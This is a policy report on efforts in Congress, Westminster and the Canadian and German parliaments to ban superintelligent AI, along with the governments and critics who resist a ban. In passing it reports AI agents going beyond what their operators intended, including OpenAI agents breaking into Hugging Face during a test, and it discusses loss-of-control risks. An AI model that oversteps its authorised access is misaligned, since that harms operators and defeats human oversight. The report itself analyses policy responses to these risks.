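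Cappelletti reports that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions has been the prospect of America slowing down while China carries on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In response, Sanders cited Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

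Reagan did not scrap American missiles before negotiating. His example is a good argument for the treaty that the bill tells the government to pursue, but a weaker one for a domestic ban that would take effect before any treaty. Sanders could reply, as Sobel does in Britain, that nobody can own an uncontrollable system as a weapon. If so, America would lose nothing by unilaterally giving up superintelligence, though it might still lose a good deal by pausing the advanced systems that come before it.

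### Who has joined them

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, are the only sponsors named in the launch coverage by the Associated Press, Roll Call and Axios. It isn't clear whether anyone has signed on since, or whether a committee has acted on the bill. Critics in mid-November were still working from the text as introduced. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

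Some of the firmest supporters of a ban work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". They and a few colleagues signed as individuals. Their support shows that some insiders share the sponsors' fear, but not how common that fear is inside the companies.

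On the right, the figure closest to Sanders is Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House. Both have campaigned against data centres, and both attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington in mid-September. Bannon's attendance is a sign that worry about AI cuts across the usual political divisions, but it doesn't amount to endorsing the bill, which no elected Republican appears to have done.

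Several people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous also did not back the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". On the same day, Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would leave American companies free to develop superintelligence if they passed inspection.

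On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a much more modest one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, which Common Dreams noted would be voluntary. Unlike the ban, the bill had a Republican sponsor from the start, but it was far weaker than Hawley's compulsory tests.

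The sponsors may be aiming beyond this Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028, and that Sanders said candidates had "got to start talking about it now". Some possible candidates were already talking about AI, but they chose regulation over a ban. That week, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

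### Casar's narrower bill and the new Congress

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. The day before his post, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes. The libertarian magazine Reason reported the post, the estimate and the interview.

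Casar described the skinny bill fairly loosely, saying that "until we have better control on the situation", companies could not simply let self-improvement continue. This sounds like a moratorium, but without a date or a test for when control is good enough. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which already treats the ability to automate AI research as a precursor to superintelligence and bans systems that have it. The skinny bill would presumably keep that part and drop the new department and the general pause.

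This makes political sense because a member of Congress can support it without believing that superintelligence is near or deciding what would count as superintelligence. It also targets something companies are doing now. Hawley and Blackburn have already backed a bill to examine systems able to modify themselves, so they are natural people for Casar to approach, though supporting tests doesn't commit them to a ban.

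A shorter bill would not necessarily be milder. AI already does a growing share of the work at the leading companies, so a strict rule against automated research would disrupt them immediately, while a ban on superintelligence might not affect them for years. Companies would therefore probably fight the shorter bill harder.

The midterm elections have improved Casar's position. Democrats won Congress in November, and he will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*). Democrats will now chair the House committees, so a hearing on self-improvement or superintelligence is much more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

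To pass a ban, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill in January, when the current Congress ends. Nobody has shown that every member of the caucus supports a ban, and even if they all did, they would provide only about half the votes needed in the House. If Congress passed the bill, Trump, who opposes new curbs on AI, could veto it.

Democrats outside the caucus are also taking an interest in the problem. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party's mainstream, recommends a special committee drawn from both chambers. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The committee could write Casar's bill or spend two years studying whether one is needed.

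### What Canadian legislators signed

British signatories had endorsed binding regulation. In June 2026, more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators put their names to a prohibition.

ControlAI's Canadian statement defines superintelligent AI as systems that could, without human direction, endanger national security, escape human control and destabilise relations between countries. Signatories accept that much AI is harmless, but they cite the same expert warnings of extinction from this kind as the British statement does, and object that several groups are trying to build it regardless. They say that protecting Canadians from its development at home and abroad "must be a national security priority", and call on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime with other countries "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI".

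Reagan used the phrase "trust but verify" for arms control with the Soviet Union, meaning that each side can check what the other is doing. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement, this one sets no conditions for lifting the prohibition. But it calls for a treaty and not for any legislation by Parliament, so a Canadian legislator could sign it and still oppose a purely Canadian ban.

The named signatories include the Liberals Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, and the Conservatives William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* also lists an independent MP and seven senators. Martin Champoux of the Bloc Québécois, which favours Quebec's independence and runs candidates only there, signed on behalf of all the party's MPs.

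The Bloc's entry probably accounts for more than half of the total. The published lists name only 15 other people, so far fewer Canadians individually decided to sign than "more than 30" suggests. But a whole parliamentary party has endorsed an international ban, which no party at Westminster is known to have done. The thirty-odd signatures also equal about 7% of the membership of the two Canadian houses, while roughly 5% of MPs and peers signed the British letter supporting a ban.

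### The hearings that came first

Samuel Buteau, who previously worked with Yoshua Bengio at the Mila research institute in Montreal, leads the Canadian campaign. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Buteau alone met 34 in February 2026. Its representatives also testified to four parliamentary committees.

Two of those witnesses testified before the Commons ethics committee on 1 December 2025. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI, asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, negotiate an international ban that also restricts precursors, and prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

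Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down. Gabriel Alfour, Leahy's colleague and one of ControlAI's founders, had 20 seconds to reply. He said Canada would lose nothing by giving up a technology that no country could control, and the chair then cut him off.

Alfour had given a fuller answer in his opening remarks, arguing that countries should not act alone against their own interests. He said banning superintelligence is in every country's interest, so each can do it immediately. But many precursors are useful. Data centres bring in money, for example, and hacking tools help armies. He said countries need an agreement to restrict these, because none should bear the burden of restrictions "while others forge ahead". He put systems that advance AI research without human oversight in a separate category, because they are useful mostly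 for AI research.

This reasoning supports Casar's skinny bill better than the full Sanders–Casar bill. The full bill would have the United States alone ban systems with any of several precursor traits, including some that Alfour thinks countries should restrict only together. He considers automated research the precursor least useful for anything besides building superintelligence. AI companies would dispute that, because faster research also gives them better products to sell.

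Alfour's distinction doesn't fully answer Hardy, either. Most of the money and military advantage may come from systems just short of superintelligence, and a country that stopped well before that point could fall behind. A domestic ban would do Canada little harm, since none of the companies leading the race is Canadian, but it would also do little good. That may be why the campaign came to focus on a treaty.

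The committee also heard from Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, on 2 February 2026 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, appeared before it three days later.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc asked Solomon what he would do about superintelligence (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Solomon said that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were worried but that Rich Sutton, another leading Canadian AI scientist, had "a slightly different view". He said the government's job was to be neither cheerleader nor doomsayer. Thériault replied that experts agreed there was a risk and disagreed only about how large it was, which he compared to whether a revolver held one, two or three bullets.

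Both were partly right. Many eminent researchers do think the risk is real, and that can justify precautions even if others disagree. But Thériault's evidence was a letter signed by more than 350 people, which shows only what those people think.

Thériault finally asked whether Solomon would recommend pausing the development of general AI and would work with other countries to prevent a race to superintelligence. The chair wanted a one-word answer, but Solomon talked about the $50 million that the government had put into its AI safety institute and did not say yes or no.

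On 15 April Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, addressed a Senate committee studying AI in communications. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) shows that only the first of his three requests, for public recognition of the risk, was unchanged from December. He again asked Canada to negotiate an international ban, but left precursors out of that request. In December he had also asked Canada to stop anyone building superintelligence on its soil, but in April he asked it only to monitor the threat and plan for different scenarios. The statement published in June also does not call for a domestic law.

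The senators were uneasy, but not all were persuaded. Duncan Wilson thought it was partly too late to contain the technology, and compared stopping companies in a few countries to "squeezing Jell-O", because the work would move elsewhere. Leahy answered that allies should set up a verification system together and then bring in hostile states. He said that if a rogue actor still tried to build superintelligence, countries should reserve the right to defend themselves as they would against weapons of mass destruction.

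That answers Wilson's objection only if governments are willing to threaten force over a computing project and can find the project in time. Leahy was at least candid about what might be needed to enforce a treaty. The short statement that Canadian legislators later signed mentions verification but not enforcement.

Paula Simons declined to question Leahy, saying she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. She turned to the other witness, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary. Laidlaw wanted Canada to update its laws on privacy, cybersecurity and online harms, and to require companies to manage the risks of AI. But she said that risk management assumes people can live with some errors, and that threats like those Leahy described needed "no-go zones". These are closer to red lines than to a ban on superintelligence,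 though a legislature could make superintelligence one of them.

### The Canadian government's answer

The government does not appear to have replied directly to the June statement, which came out days before the national AI strategy. Solomon had to address the subject in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

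Solomon said such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). He cited a planned privacy law, a new regulator with power over big companies, and Bengio's research on safe AI. A privacy regulator might make AI companies handle personal data more carefully, but it would do little to ensure that anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

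A week later, at a conference in Montreal, someone asked Solomon whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied. The same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is safe by design. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) also quotes him calling the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing".

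The LawZero money is a substantial response to the danger, and a government that thought the warnings absurd probably wouldn't have spent it. But the government is betting that scientists can make very powerful AI safe, while the legislators ask in their statement for governments to prevent one kind of powerful AI altogether. The two are compatible if superintelligence is delayed until the research has produced results, but Solomon has not said that it should be.

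The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Canada also joined 19 other countries at the United Nations on 22 September in calling for stronger oversight of AI. This was a public commitment to international action, which Thériault had asked for in February, but oversight falls far short of the prohibition that more than 30 Canadian legislators wanted Canada to negotiate.

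### A single German signature

In April 2026, the web page for ControlAI's German statement listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. The statement was closely copied from the Canadian one. It included a line that protecting Germans must be a priority, but still had the words "Canada should negotiate" in the passage on the treaty. The page also had an invitation for members of the House of Lords to sign, along with the British draft bill.

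ControlAI was evidently still preparing its German campaign, and more members may have signed since. Mieves presumably agreed to a version that asked Germany to negotiate. Alfour had told the Canadian committee in December that the group was also approaching lawmakers in the European Union, but one signatory is weak evidence of support in Germany, let alone in Europe.

### How far each country has gone

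Neither Britain nor the United States has gone further than introducing a bill. Canada's furthest known step is a question to a minister, although many more legislators have backed a later statement there.

| Country | Highest known step towards a ban | Date | Party of those who took it | Other support for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bill introduced in the Commons | 8 September 2026 | Labour | More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, Stan reported; they include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP members |
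| United States | Bill introduced in Congress (S. 5493) | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | Independent and Democratic | Employees of AI companies; no Republican sponsor named at the launch |
| Canada | Question to the AI minister about a pause and international action | 5 February 2026 | Bloc Québécois | More than 30 MPs and senators signed a call for a treaty in June 2026; they include Liberals, Conservatives, the Bloc and independents |
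| Germany | Signature on a campaign statement | By April 2026 | Social Democratic | No other signatory listed in April 2026 |

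## Governments that decline a ban: Britain, the United States and China

Neither the British nor the US government has offered to support a ban on superintelligence. British ministers have explained why at some length. The Trump administration has said less about its reasons, though in June it forced a company to withdraw two of the most advanced AI models for almost three weeks. Chinese officials have dismissed Western warnings as fearmongering, but they have also talked of keeping AI under human control.

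### What became of Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill.

Eighteen months later, despite its firm commitment to regulate, the government had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation on one, as Lord Clement-Jones complained in the Lords on 26 January 2026. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that she would keep peers informed "should and when" the government held a consultation "ahead of any potential legislation", which left both the consultation and the law uncertain.

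On 16 July a minister told the Lords about a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", meant to ensure that regulation helps the economy take advantage of AI. When peers asked about rules for AI itself, she said the government would legislate where it needed to, and that rules for particular uses of AI worked best (Westminster Brief).

By December the government was arguing against the kind of law Labour had promised. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of advanced models in a BBC interview on 6 December. Testing is one of the mildest duties binding regulation could impose, so if ministers won't require it, not much remains of the manifesto commitment. However, an amendment they proposed to a cybersecurity bill in October may serve some of the same purposes.

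### What ministers have said

| Date | Speaker | On the risk | On legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister | Superintelligence is uncertain, but the possibility "must be taken seriously" | Further steps "where required" |
| 29 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd | Nobody can be sure how AI will develop | Would not speculate |
| 3 February 2026 | Lord Leong | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | "Where necessary", without stifling innovation |
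| 16 July 2026 | A minister in the Lords | The government must stay alert to AI's risks and opportunities | Will act on gaps in the law "if we need to" |
| 8 September 2026 | The government, on Sobel's bill | Some national security risks may need narrower measures | A ban is not the "right approach" |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan, by then in the cabinet | Britain is entering "the age of super intelligence" | "Wherever necessary" |
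| 6 December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds | The public understandably wants clear action | A law could be "counterproductive" |

Ministers now describe the risk in much more serious terms, but their position on legislation has hardly changed. They keep promising to legislate when necessary, and none of these answers includes a test for when that would be.

### The case for evidence first

Baroness Lloyd made the government's fullest case in her reply to the moratorium debate on 29 January, published in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She argued that the government should act on evidence because nobody knows how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The AI Security Institute, the state body that studies the most advanced models, collects that evidence. By the time of the debate, it had tested more than 30 models, and developers were using its findings to strengthen their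 safeguards. Narayan's December answer (Parallel Parliament) had given the institute the same role and listed loss of control among the risks it studies.

Lloyd also argued that existing regulators can deal with most AI at the point where people use it. The Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, was reviewing how AI might change financial services, and it knows banks better than a new AI regulator would. For problems that cross borders, she pointed to international work such as the network the institute coordinates, which includes the United States, the European Union, Canada and Kenya. The network tries to improve how governments measure what a model can do, rather than working on what companies may build.

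Her last argument, about growth, was that leading in the development and use of AI would "keep us safest of all", because "it matters who influences and builds" the technology. A country with its own AI companies and data centres has more say in how others design these systems than one that only buys them. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported that the minister used this argument to dismiss the call for a moratorium.

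This is a sensible way to govern most AI, because a regulator that sees a tool doing harm can usually correct it. It is less reassuring for superintelligence, where campaigners fear that nobody could undo a first mistake. Lord Hunt had made that point three days earlier by quoting the institute's warning that the worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". In the same exchange, Baroness Harding worried that the institute was only working out what AI does, not what it should do. Lord Browne questioned the growth argument, noting that AI developers had themselves repeatedly asked for tighter controls and that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation.

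The institute also has no power to make companies cooperate, as a peer pointed out in July. Lord Leong had told the Lords in February that it tests models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" (Hansard (2026)). Campaigners use "red line" to mean a point at which a company must stop, but he didn't say that a company would have to stop if its model crossed one. The institute can report that a model is able to copy itself, but it cannot order the developer to act on that finding.

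### A new prime minister and a new tone

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. When a peer asked on 16 July whether the new prime minister supported leaving AI to existing regulators, a government minister talked about the regulators' funding and didn't answer the question.

Burnham soon gave the subject more weight by bringing Narayan into the cabinet and setting up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September about cases over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. Narayan added that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

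The next day the government declined to support Sobel's ban. That week it also rejected an emergency "kill switch", because it said blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarised the BBC's report. This objection is good for a model that anyone can download, but weaker for one running in a British data centre, which ministers could switch off if they had the power that Sobel's amendment would have given them.

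Narayan defended the preference for institutions over new laws in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) uses the mills of the Industrial Revolution as its main example. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

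His critics can also use this example, because Parliament created the inspectors through a new Factory Act, which limited children's working hours and let them enter mills to enforce the limits. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 specialists but no comparable law to enforce.

Narayan announced several practical measures the same day. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the government would:

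- extend a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in government software
- plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm
- explore how British expertise in hardware could help to verify what AI developers say about their systems
- consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the risk of losing control of AI.

Better verification could eventually help enforce an international ban, because each country would need to check that the others were complying. The other measures mostly prepare Britain for accidents and attacks.

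Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This was a request with no penalty, and it concerned release rather than development. A company can lose control of a system before deciding whether to release it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

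### The institute's letter

Burnham went further on 30 November, in evidence to a committee of senior MPs. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

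Burnham told MPs that comments from various sources had pointed to "a change in our posture" (Byrne). In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and set out a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In January, Baroness Lloyd had said that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable.

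Instead of a ban, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency. The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Burnham would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced models and strengthening cyber defences.

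Taken literally, Burnham's principle would rule out any AI that people couldn't control, and Sobel thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But Burnham did not say that a company must stop work if it can't show that it would stay in control. Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that ministers have now received the evidence they said they were waiting for. However, the institute was careful to say how uncertain it was, and the passages Burnham read to the committee contained no recommendation for a particular law. A minister could accept all of this evidence and still prefer an agreement on standards to a ban.

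The change has also been uneven across the government. In September Lord Goldsmith, who wants a moratorium, asked what talks ministers were holding about regulating superintelligence internationally. Lord Wood, for the Foreign Office, mentioned the institute's work with other countries and described Britain's "context-based regulatory approach" in almost the same words that Baroness Lloyd had used in January (UK Parliament). In early December the health secretary, Wes Streeting, called the risks of AI largely "traditional challenges with modern technology" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*), although the prime minister had announced a tipping point a week earlier.

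### Has Britain already banned it?

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan also argued that Britain need not legislate because it had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

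John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on other people's work without permission may infringe their copyright but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The owners can sue, which makes training expensive and risky. A developer that buys licences or uses its own material can go ahead.

The government is trying to end the shortage of data centres. In January Baroness Lloyd listed five AI growth zones meant to speed up the building of data centres, along with more public computing power and over £500 million for British AI start-ups. If those policies succeed, the obstacle Narayan relies on will shrink. His argument also covers only part of Sobel's bill, which would ban deploying and operating superintelligence as well as developing it. A foreign company would not need British data centres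 to train a system abroad.

Narayan's argument has some merit. As in Canada, a purely domestic ban in Britain would have little effect, good or bad, because no company seems likely to build superintelligence there soon. But the argument doesn't address supporters' main reason for wanting the law, which is to take a first step towards a treaty.

### The fear of losing access to American models

Reynolds made a more practical case on 6 December. He pointed out that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China. If Britain imposed legal duties and developers withheld their models in response, he argued, the country would lose useful technology without making the models any safer. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for," he said. He acknowledged that people wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps, but said that passing a law would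 not simply make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Britain does depend heavily on foreign models, for defence as well as business. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives Reynolds some support. The research found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI law. More regulation may therefore mean more delay. But the gap is only four percentage points, and Britain reached 7% without any AI statute, so something else must explain much of the delay.

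The government's own testing also depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks working with both to "retain access" to unreleased models for the AI Security Institute. Reynolds could take this as a reason not to antagonise either. Supporters of regulation could reply that Britain shouldn't rely on tests that a foreign company or government can end at any time. The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called on developers to allow independent tests before releasing their most powerful models.

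The government has nonetheless sought some powers over AI companies through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it proposed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith, who opposes what appears to be the same clause, thinks it goes much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could fall within the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

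If Smith is right, ministers could order tests in particular cases while refusing to require them of everyone. That would bring Britain closer to Labour's promise than anything else the government has done, but a company that took the tests could still build superintelligence.

Reynolds was answering a question about compulsory testing, and his argument applies less clearly to a ban. A law that banned only superintelligence would give an American company no reason to withhold today's models from Britain. But Sobel's bill also restricts precursors, so it could affect models that British companies already use.

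Ministers and campaigners mostly agree that other countries need to act, and both want to use Britain's G20 presidency to make that happen. They disagree on whether Britain should legislate first and on what an international agreement should forbid.

### The United States: broad powers without a general rule

The Trump administration mainly argues that America is winning and should not slow down. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. These stated views leave little room for either the domestic law or the international agreement that campaigners want.

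Trump has kept to this position even as prominent AI executives have moved away from it. Cappelletti reported in September 2026 that Trump's resistance to more government oversight put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence" the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Their bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

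Sanders, a political opponent of Trump, responded that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown. An administration could also reasonably worry that China would not observe a halt.

In practice, the Trump administration has intervened in AI more forcefully than Britain has. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the measures in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its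 two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

These measures show that the American government can, within days and without a new law, stop a company from offering a model. This weakens the claim that governments have no practical means of restraining AI companies. But the administration acted against two existing models. It did not prohibit further development, and Anthropic could presumably keep building more capable systems while those models were unavailable.

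Officials also kept their decisions private. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can't easily predict what would lead officials to intervene, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill could argue that if the federal government is going to license AI anyway, Congress should write the rules. That is a good argument for the bill's new department, but not enough to justify a permanent ban.

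Besides early access and case-by-case intervention, the administration has been willing to talk to China. Cappelletti reported that AI safety was likely to be a central subject when Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September. Two months later Burnham spoke of the need for "guardrails", which he called Trump's phrase. Trump may therefore accept some limits, but the word normally implies controls on development rather than a halt to it.

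### China: human control without the alarm

Chinese officials say that people should control AI, but they object to how some Western figures describe the danger. In September, Amodei published an essay warning that swarms of autonomous bots could take over the internet. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

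Guo was not necessarily rejecting limits on AI. Amodei has long argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, so a Chinese official has reasons to distrust him that have little to do with safety. Guo complained about confrontation and competition as well as fearmongering, which left room for an agreement that treated China as an equal partner. But he gave no sign that China would slow down because an American executive thought it should.

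Xi himself spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai of AI that would "always remain under human control". The magazine presents this as something Xi expects to happen. If so, he sees less need for a ban than the campaigners do. If he meant that governments must ensure this, his position is close to Burnham's, and also doesn't settle what should happen to a system that nobody can control.

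Instead of a ban, China mainly favours international governance in which it has a leading role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI at the same conference in July 2025. Such a body could one day host talks on superintelligence, but Li presented it as a way to share AI's benefits as well as coordinate rules.

Treaty supporters have reason to be encouraged that Xi talks about human control at all. But the kind of arms-control agreement Sanders wants depends on inspection, and neither Xi's remark nor Guo's commits China to letting anyone inspect its AI companies.

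## Critics who oppose any statutory ban

Ministers who decline to ban superintelligence usually leave themselves room to legislate later. Some think tanks and academics oppose any statutory ban, because they think it would do harm or would outlaw something that isn't coming. Some of these objections conflict, since it is hard to argue both that superintelligence would decide the contest with China and that it is science fiction.

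### The benefits a ban would give up

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the American ban "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In his statement (ITIF, 2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. People already enjoy some of these benefits, he wrote, while many of the worst dangers are still speculative. He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of better systems.

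Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made a bolder version of the argument in July in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Someone might use AI to design a deadly virus, but the same AI might design a vaccine against it, or even a universal one. Kaplan thinks AI could also help with asteroids, runaway climate change and collapsing supply chains. If so, a ban could make human extinction more likely.

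Supporters of a ban reply that specialised AI would remain lawful. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. In the Lords moratorium debate, Lord Tarassenko gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, in a speech republished by Westminster Brief. AlphaFold is already superhuman at that one task, so medicine can benefit from superhuman AI without a system that is superhuman at everything. Kaplan's most detailed example is self-driving vehicles, which he expects to cut the toll of road accidents by 80% to 90%. These are also a specialised use of AI, so a ban on superintelligence would not stop them.

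This is a good reply to the permanent ban but a weaker one to the American pause. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. General-purpose models well short of superintelligence can pass that threshold. Kaplan says Stanford researchers in many fields, from physics to history, describe current AI systems as transforming their work. They could presumably keep using existing models but would have to wait for better ones. Castro called the bill a ban "on future advances", which exaggerates the scope of the permanent ban but describes the pause fairly well.

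Specialised AI also can't provide benefits that only superintelligence could bring. A moratorium would delay those benefits, and people might die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. If the chance of extinction is substantial, the delay is probably still justified, because a late cure would help later patients, while extinction is irreversible. But this reasoning supports waiting until the technology is safe rather than banning it permanently.

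### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

Castro also argued that the ban would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", because China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped. The worry is common in Washington. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) gives concern about hampering American companies as one reason politicians haven't agreed on how far to regulate AI.

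For a national ban on superintelligence to hand the lead to a rival, four things must be true:

1. The rival would continue if America stopped.
2. It could get the chips, money and expertise to succeed.
3. It could control what it built, and so gain power from it.
4. Governments could not negotiate and enforce a halt that bound both sides.

Trump assumed superintelligence could be controlled when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Three years earlier, the free-market R Street Institute (2023) had called bans and pauses futile because of how other nations would respond, and had called a global regulatory authority "unwise". It preferred continuous communication between countries and developers, and agreements on some malicious uses.

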